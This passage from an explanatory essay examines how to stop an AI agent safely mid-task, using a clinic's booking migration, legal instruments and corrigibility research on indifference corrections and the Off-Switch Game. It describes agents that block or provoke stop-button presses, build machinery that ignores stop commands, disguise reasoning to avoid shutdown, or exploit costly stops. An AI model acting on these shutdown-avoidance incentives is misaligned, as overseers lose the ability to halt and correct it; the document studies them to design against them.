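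Often the manager won't know whether the agent is sound, because she pressed stop when something looked odd. If she wrongly suspects a sound agent, the clinic loses some staff time, but if she trusts a bad one, the agent gets several more minutes with patients' records. An immediate stop is therefore the better default, provided somebody else can get to the urgent items in time.

The hardest case is at five to midnight, when the manager is at home and nobody with access to the old system is answering the phone. She could then allow the agent to take only one action, cancelling the switch-off. This is still risky with an agent she doesn't trust, but much less risky than letting it decide what needs securing.

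### Limits on the permission

These cases suggest four limits on a controlled stop:

- **Time.** The permission should end well before the nearest deadline. Cancelling the switch-off, calling off the second agent and writing a report take only a few tool calls, so ten calls or five minutes would be generous. If the agent needs longer, it has to ask a person.
- **Permitted actions.** The agent may cancel calls and jobs that it started, recall work it passed on, and report. It may not make new commitments, contact outsiders or change its logs. It should leave the lock in place until a person has decided which system the clinic will use.
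- **Approval.** A person must approve anything irreversible and anything that would also advance the original task, such as resending the six misdirected texts. If nobody replies, the agent leaves the item alone and lists it.
- **Verification.** The independent check that follows any stop should also compare the agent's list with the harness's log.

The harness should also tell the manager immediately that her stop order has arrived and what is still running. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled an Underground carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. The alarm worked, but they saw little or no response, and about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. A manager who sees no response could do something similarly drastic, such as shutting down the server that holds the records she needs.

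### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring a safe stop. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people overseeing a high-risk AI system, such as one used in recruitment, must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The provider, the firm that supplies the system, must build this in. The deployer, the organisation using the system, assigns people to oversee it and must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

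No provider has to comply with this article yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. An agent that moves clinic appointments probably isn't high-risk.

The Act doesn't define a safe state or explain how a system should reach one. Perez argues that for an agent, a safe state depends on where someone halts it and what they preserve, which the Act leaves open. The Act also gives no public authority the power to use the stop, though authorities have separate powers to have a system withdrawn or disabled.

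Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

| Instrument | What it provides |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers build in a stop, and deployers suspend risky use |
| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
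| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | After a serious incident, developers and providers fix, suspend or recall the system, and the state can require this |
| South Korea's Framework Act on AI | A minister can order a firm to end a breach of its safety duties |
| China's generative AI measures (2023) | Providers stop producing illegal content, and regulators can suspend the service |
| China's measures on human-like AI (2026) | Providers limit or stop a service that poses a major security threat, and store the records |
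| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers revoke the licence of a customer who disables the labelling of AI-made content |

Only the first three provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mainly affect a service or the right to use a system. The total of seven depends on Perez's definitions, which include orders that may only indirectly force a firm to stop a system. The survey also leaves out laws for particular activities, such as driving, so an agent that controls a vehicle may face additional rules.

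These seven instruments contain very little that resembles a duty to make work safe after a stop. The 2026 Chinese measures come nearest, because they require the provider to keep records and tell users before a service ends. Some American proposals go further. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would preserve a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and its operating data when the government orders a stop. A California bill, vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Neither bill sets out the order in which to shut things down.

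### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out the character and behaviour Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It describes pausing or stopping as a "null action" that is rarely harmful. Anthropic wants Claude to comply with its genuine requests to pause or stop, and to voice any disagreement without ignoring or undermining them.

This is a sound rule for an agent that might resist, because the agent can't then argue that stopping would do more harm than carrying on. But it fits a frozen draft better than the clinic, where the harm comes from a switch-off that goes ahead if the agent does nothing. "Rarely" leaves room for such cases, but the passage doesn't discuss how to deal with them. Elsewhere the document compares Claude to a building contractor, who does what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others.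 That comparison is about what work Claude may do, but a contractor also has duties after the client says stop.

Claude should doubt unverified messages that claim to come from Anthropic, but it can be less wary of requests to be more cautious. It would therefore probably be more willing to follow an unverified "stop" than an unverified "carry on". This is usually right, but a stranger could use a fake stop to leave a job half-finished when stopping does the most harm.

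OpenAI's Model Spec lists controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit damage from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in the details of vague instructions while carefully controlling their real-world effects. A scheduled switch-off is such an effect, so these principles would favour cancelling it. But after an order to stop, cancelling it could also count as exceeding the agent's instructions. The person giving the order can avoid this conflict by stating which securing actions the agent may still take.

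These documents guide training but don't guarantee behaviour, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to theirs. The companies' separate policies on dangerous capabilities don't solve this problem, because according to Perez, those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI make no provision for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft's general standard for its AI products is closer to what the clinic needs, because it requires developers to describe a rollback plan and how long it takes to turn features off for everyone.

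### Why the duty has to fall on firms

A contractor's duty to protect a site works partly because the contractor faces consequences for neglecting it. The contractor has to pay for repairs, neighbours can sue, and the authorities can prosecute. An AI agent has no money, licence or legal liability, so it can't bear a duty in this sense. Telling it to secure its work only specifies how it should behave, and a firm has to be responsible for whether it does.

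Blaming whoever pressed stop would be a mistake. Legal scholars use the term "liability sponge" for a human supervisor who absorbs the blame for an automated system without really controlling it. If the clinic's manager were responsible for everything the agent left behind, she would have a reason to hesitate before stopping it.

Each party should instead be responsible for what it controls. The firm that makes the harness can ensure that a stop works, that the log covers scheduled and delegated work, and that the agent's permission to secure its work expires. The clinic can name someone with access to both booking systems and decide what its patients need. The supplier of the old system can make the switch-off easy to find and cancel. The model's developer can train the model to stay within its permission and report honestly, but the developer can't see what the clinic has connected to the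 agent.

Perez's study of past incidents gives some support for starting with the firms that build these systems. Two AI models classified 1,213 cases of harm, and in about 80% of them nothing had stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, the obstacle for agents and physical machines was mostly a lack of technical means, not legal authority. The study covers stopping, not cleaning up afterwards, but a firm that hasn't built a working way to stop its system is unlikely to have built a way to stop it safely.

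Dividing the duty creates a coordination problem. According to Perez, none of the instruments surveyed requires the firms behind a single agent to cooperate in stopping it. The EU's AI Act requires written agreements between a provider and the suppliers of its tools and components, but only to help the provider comply with the Act. The Act can also shift the provider's duties to a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk system, even if the original provider is better able to stop it. Perez proposes an interruption plan, agreed before the agent starts work, that binds every firm whose help would be needed to stop it.

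Such a plan can't assume the model will be available. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Any business that relied on one of them to secure an agent's unfinished work would have lost that ability. The clinic therefore needs a person or an ordinary program that can cancel the switch-off without any AI model, much as a building owner needs someone to run the pumps after dismissing the contractor.

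## The cost of stopping an agent, and whether to compensate it

The clinic pays for someone to be ready to cancel the old booking system's switch-off and to do any tidying up afterwards. Some of the cost of stopping an agent also falls on people who had no part in the decision.

### Who bears the costs

Standby, preservation and remobilization all have counterparts when an agent stops, but the amounts are very different.

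| Cost | Construction counterpart | At the clinic | Who bears it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the agent ready to resume | Standby | Storing its files and working text | The clinic or its software supplier |
| Keeping unfinished work harmless | Preservation | Checking two systems during every phone call | The clinic |
| Starting again | Remobilization | Working out again what the agent had already found | The clinic |
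| Cleaning up | Repairs | Restoring records and sending a second text | The clinic |
| Losses to outsiders | Damage to neighbouring property | A morning off work for an appointment that no longer exists | The patient |

Standby is usually the smallest of these costs. An idle excavator costs its daily hire, but a paused agent only takes up storage. *DeltaBox* (2026) gives timings for two systems that save an agent's entire working environment, including its memory. One took 0.84 seconds to save and 0.64 to restore, and the other took 1.07 and 0.42. A simpler method, which copied only the files, took 14.2 seconds to restore because it had to restart the agent and repeat its earlier actions. Repeating actions is harmless in a private folder, but at the clinic it could send patients the same texts twice.

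Restarting an agent loses more after a long run. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark on which agents do AI research for 12 to 24 hours, reports that a plain restart loses the agent's understanding of the code, its experimental findings and its plan. The benchmark's own agent therefore saves its full transcript after every turn. When it resumes, the harness deletes any tool call that has no recorded result, and the agent continues as if it had not been interrupted. This suits isolated research, but at the clinic, the deleted call might be a payment that went through.

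Sometimes a spending limit stops an agent mid-task. While agents were helping to produce *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), an account reached its limit and 29 agent runs failed, 12 of them part-way through. The coordinating agent checked the logs and launched new agents for the unfinished items only, telling each to read and complete its predecessor's partial file.

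There is little evidence on the total cost of such recoveries. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) measures progress in actions and leaves out the cost of model calls, checks and storage. It also warns that irreversible effects could change the results.

Stopping or redirecting an agent can also save money. Zou and colleagues found that when users dropped a requirement mid-task, agents told of the change took on average 1.7 to 8.1 fewer actions, and most models processed less text.

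A contract can divide these costs between the clinic and its supplier much as FIDIC divides them between owner and contractor. If the manager stops an agent that is working properly because she has changed her mind, the clinic should pay for the work done and the clean-up. If the agent was sending test results to an outside address because of a fault in the supplier's software, the supplier should pay, as a contractor does for weak concrete. The clinic should compensate patients for their losses and then recover the money from the supplier if it can, because patients have no contract with the supplier and shouldn't have to find out whose fault it was.

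The cost of a stop is harder to divide when a public authority orders it. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026 because of a government order, customers waited until 1 July for full access, according to Perez. Most of those customers had nothing to do with the order. None of the 40 instruments in Perez's survey fully specifies when a stopped system may resume.

### Correcting the agent's reward

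The agent pays none of these bills, but researchers have proposed something that resembles compensating it. In their models, an agent chooses the action with the highest expected value under its goal, meaning the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. If a stop would lower that value, the agent has a reason to prevent it. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined guarding against a dangerous AI by having someone ready to blow it up. The threat wouldn't guarantee good behaviour, because the AI could try to take control of the explosives or the person. Armstrong proposed instead making the AI indifferent to being blown up.

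*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) shows why a fixed reward for shutting down can give an agent a reason to interfere with its stop button. If the reward is too low, the agent gains by preventing anyone from pressing the button. If it is too high, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose.

The indifference methods replace the fixed reward with a correction that depends on the situation. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, define it for an agent whose goal changes part-way through a task:

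correction = V(old) − V(new)

V(old) is the total reward the agent could expect from then on if it kept the old goal and pursued it as well as possible. V(new) is the total it expects under the new goal, given how it will actually behave. The agent receives the correction once, just after the change.

Suppose the clinic's agent expects 6 more points from moving the remaining appointments. The manager changes its goal to securing the work, from which it expects 2 points. The correction is 6 − 2 = 4, so the agent expects 2 + 4 = 6 points after the change, as before. Without the correction, it would gain by blocking the change whenever doing so lost it fewer than 4 points. If it expected 9 points from securing the work, the correction would be 6 − 9 = −3, which removes the reason to provoke a stop.

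Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate the method with a robot at a concert. It first gives wristbands to people who seem old enough to drink, then serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It earns a point for each drink it serves, so it does best by giving everyone a wristband, with an expected score of 0.99 points per person, against about 0.50 if it judges age by appearance. A correction between the two tasks cancels the points the robot stands to earn from serving drinks, so it goes back to judging people's ages when it hands out wristbands.

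The online post *indifference and compensatory rewards* describes the correction as a reward that "we need to pay" the agent so that it doesn't resist a change. It also identifies a case where the correction is zero. Some learning agents estimate the value of their actions independently of how they are currently behaving. Interrupting such an agent changes its behaviour but not its reward, so it needs no compensation.

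### What the correction fails to secure

An agent with this correction has no reason to keep its own stop mechanism working. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that starts a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. The agent would not accept even a tiny loss to make the machinery obey a stop command.

Compensating an agent for being stopped can lead it to choose machinery that ignores the stop command. Suppose, as an invented example, that a project is worth 100 points with such machinery and 99 with machinery that obeys, because the stop function takes time to write. If someone presses the button, the shutdown goal gives −1,000 points if the machinery keeps running and 0 if it halts. The correction makes up the difference between the project's value and the shutdown score, so it is 100 − (−1,000) = 1,100 for the machinery that ignores the command and 99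 − 0 = 99 for the machinery that obeys. The agent's totals after the button is pressed are therefore 100 and 99, so it chooses the machinery that ignores the command. FIDIC contracts avoid this mistake by not paying contractors for damage caused by their failure to protect the works.

Another problem is that the agent can gain by arranging its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that will receive 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5 points from watching the toss. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses its stop button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10 points when it isn't stopped. The correction for being stopped raises its value after tails to 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't make heads more likely.

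Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, review a later version called causal indifference. It calculates what the agent could achieve if someone set the instruction from outside, regardless of what the agent had done to influence it. An agent designed this way has reason to prepare for a stop and to avoid creating helpers that ignore one. But it still has no reason to keep the human properly informed, so it might not mention the midnight switch-off.

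Small errors in the design also matter. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that sets the reward for shutting down equal to what the agent expects once it has reached the button. The agent may still avoid the button, or take it apart if its components are slightly useful elsewhere. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that their correction is unstable, because the agent would expect neither a gain nor a loss from deleting it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new goal, to give the agent a small reason to keep the correction.

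In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) proposes a reward scheme that lets an agent refuse a stop without penalty. The agent's reward for each action is what it would have expected after refusing, plus a small bonus if it accepts. Suppose going straight to its target and refusing a stop is worth 10, and disabling the stop signal first is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1, the agent earns the most, 10.1, by going straight there and accepting a stop. Hudson proves that the scheme does not reduce performance under certain conditions, and reports that it worked in simple simulated grids. A version written into a language model's instructions greatly reduced how often the model disguised its reasoning to avoid shutdown.

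Hudson's method makes an agent accept a stop, but the original goal must still include any requirement that the stop do no harm. Soares and colleagues faced the same difficulty, and assumed that programmers could specify safe shutdown, though they called this assumption unrealistic. They asked what an agent should do if it had begun to construct a building. Halting the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the building would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days.

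### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which an agent has a reason to accept a stop without any correction. A robot tries to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Being off has a value of zero.

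Suppose letting a robot continue is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and only the human knows which. Continuing without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average. Letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the robot only when continuing would do harm. The robot therefore does better by leaving the decision to the human.

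The result depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Neth (2025) adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not value learning what people want, or might not be certain that the human's choice will reveal it.

### When a stop leaves work half-finished

A value of zero for being off fits a robot that hasn't started, but the clinic's agent has already moved 412 appointments, so stopping it does some damage. The following version of the game, adapted for this comparison and not found in the paper, keeps the same probabilities but gives stopping a negative value.

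| Cost of stopping | Continue without asking | Stop without asking | Let an informed human decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | −2 | −5 | 4 |
| 1, after making safe | −2 | −1 | 5.6 |
| 25 | −2 | −25 | −2 |

If stopping has a cost of 5, letting the human decide is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If making safe cuts the cost to 1, including the cost of making safe, the value rises to 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6. Both values are much better than that of continuing regardless, so a moderately costly stop doesn't justify leaving the human out.

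The gain of 1.6 is an average over all runs, including those that nobody stops. Preparations that the clinic makes for every run, such as checkpoints, are therefore worth up to 1.6 points per run in this example. Measures it needs only after a stop are worth up to 4 points per stop, provided they stay within the limits on what an agent may do once stopped.

Once the loss from stopping exceeds 20, the human lets even a harmful job continue, because stopping it would be worse. An agent could exploit this by increasing the loss that stopping it would cause. Carey and Everitt prevent this by requiring an agent to be "cautious", meaning that people can always shut it down without being worse off than a neutral baseline. The clinic's agent fails this requirement as soon as it schedules the switch-off.

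Mathematically, the original zero is only a reference point. Adding 5 to every value in the second row makes being off worth 0 and continuing worth 15 or −15, and the robot's best choice stays the same. But the original game has only one way of being off, so it doesn't include the difference between a secured job and an abandoned one. Some later models keep the zero and instead count the use of the human's attention as a loss. In one version of *The Oversight Game* (2025), shutdown is worth zero and a loss occurs when the AI asks the human.

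The adaptation also requires the human to know what stopping will cost. If continuing is worth −3 and stopping costs 5, a manager who sees only that the job is going badly will make things worse by stopping it. The agent may know the cost of stopping when she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that such gaps in knowledge can give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off, even when it is trying to help. This is another reason for the harness to show the manager what is still running.

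### How a correction differs from a payment

A contractor is a business with its own interests. A suspension costs it money, and it can refuse a bad contract, dispute the bill or go to court. The correction is a number in an agent's design. Nobody pays it, and using it doesn't imply that the agent has suffered a loss or is owed anything. The correction also has to be exact, whereas a contractor that recovers most of its costs may still obey an order to stop because it faces legal penalties and wants more work.

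The clinic couldn't apply the correction to an agent built on a current language model anyway, because such a model doesn't work out its actions from a reward formula that the clinic could edit. The model's developer has more influence, through training. If stopped runs score nothing and finished runs score full marks, training may favour finishing. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to reward deference during training and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown.

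If the supplier of the clinic's agent charges $2 for each appointment moved, it loses $1,176 in fees when the manager stops the agent with 588 appointments left, so it has a reason to make stopping awkward. The clinic could remove much of that reason by agreeing in advance to pay a fixed fee for a safe stop, much as construction contracts cover a contractor's costs.
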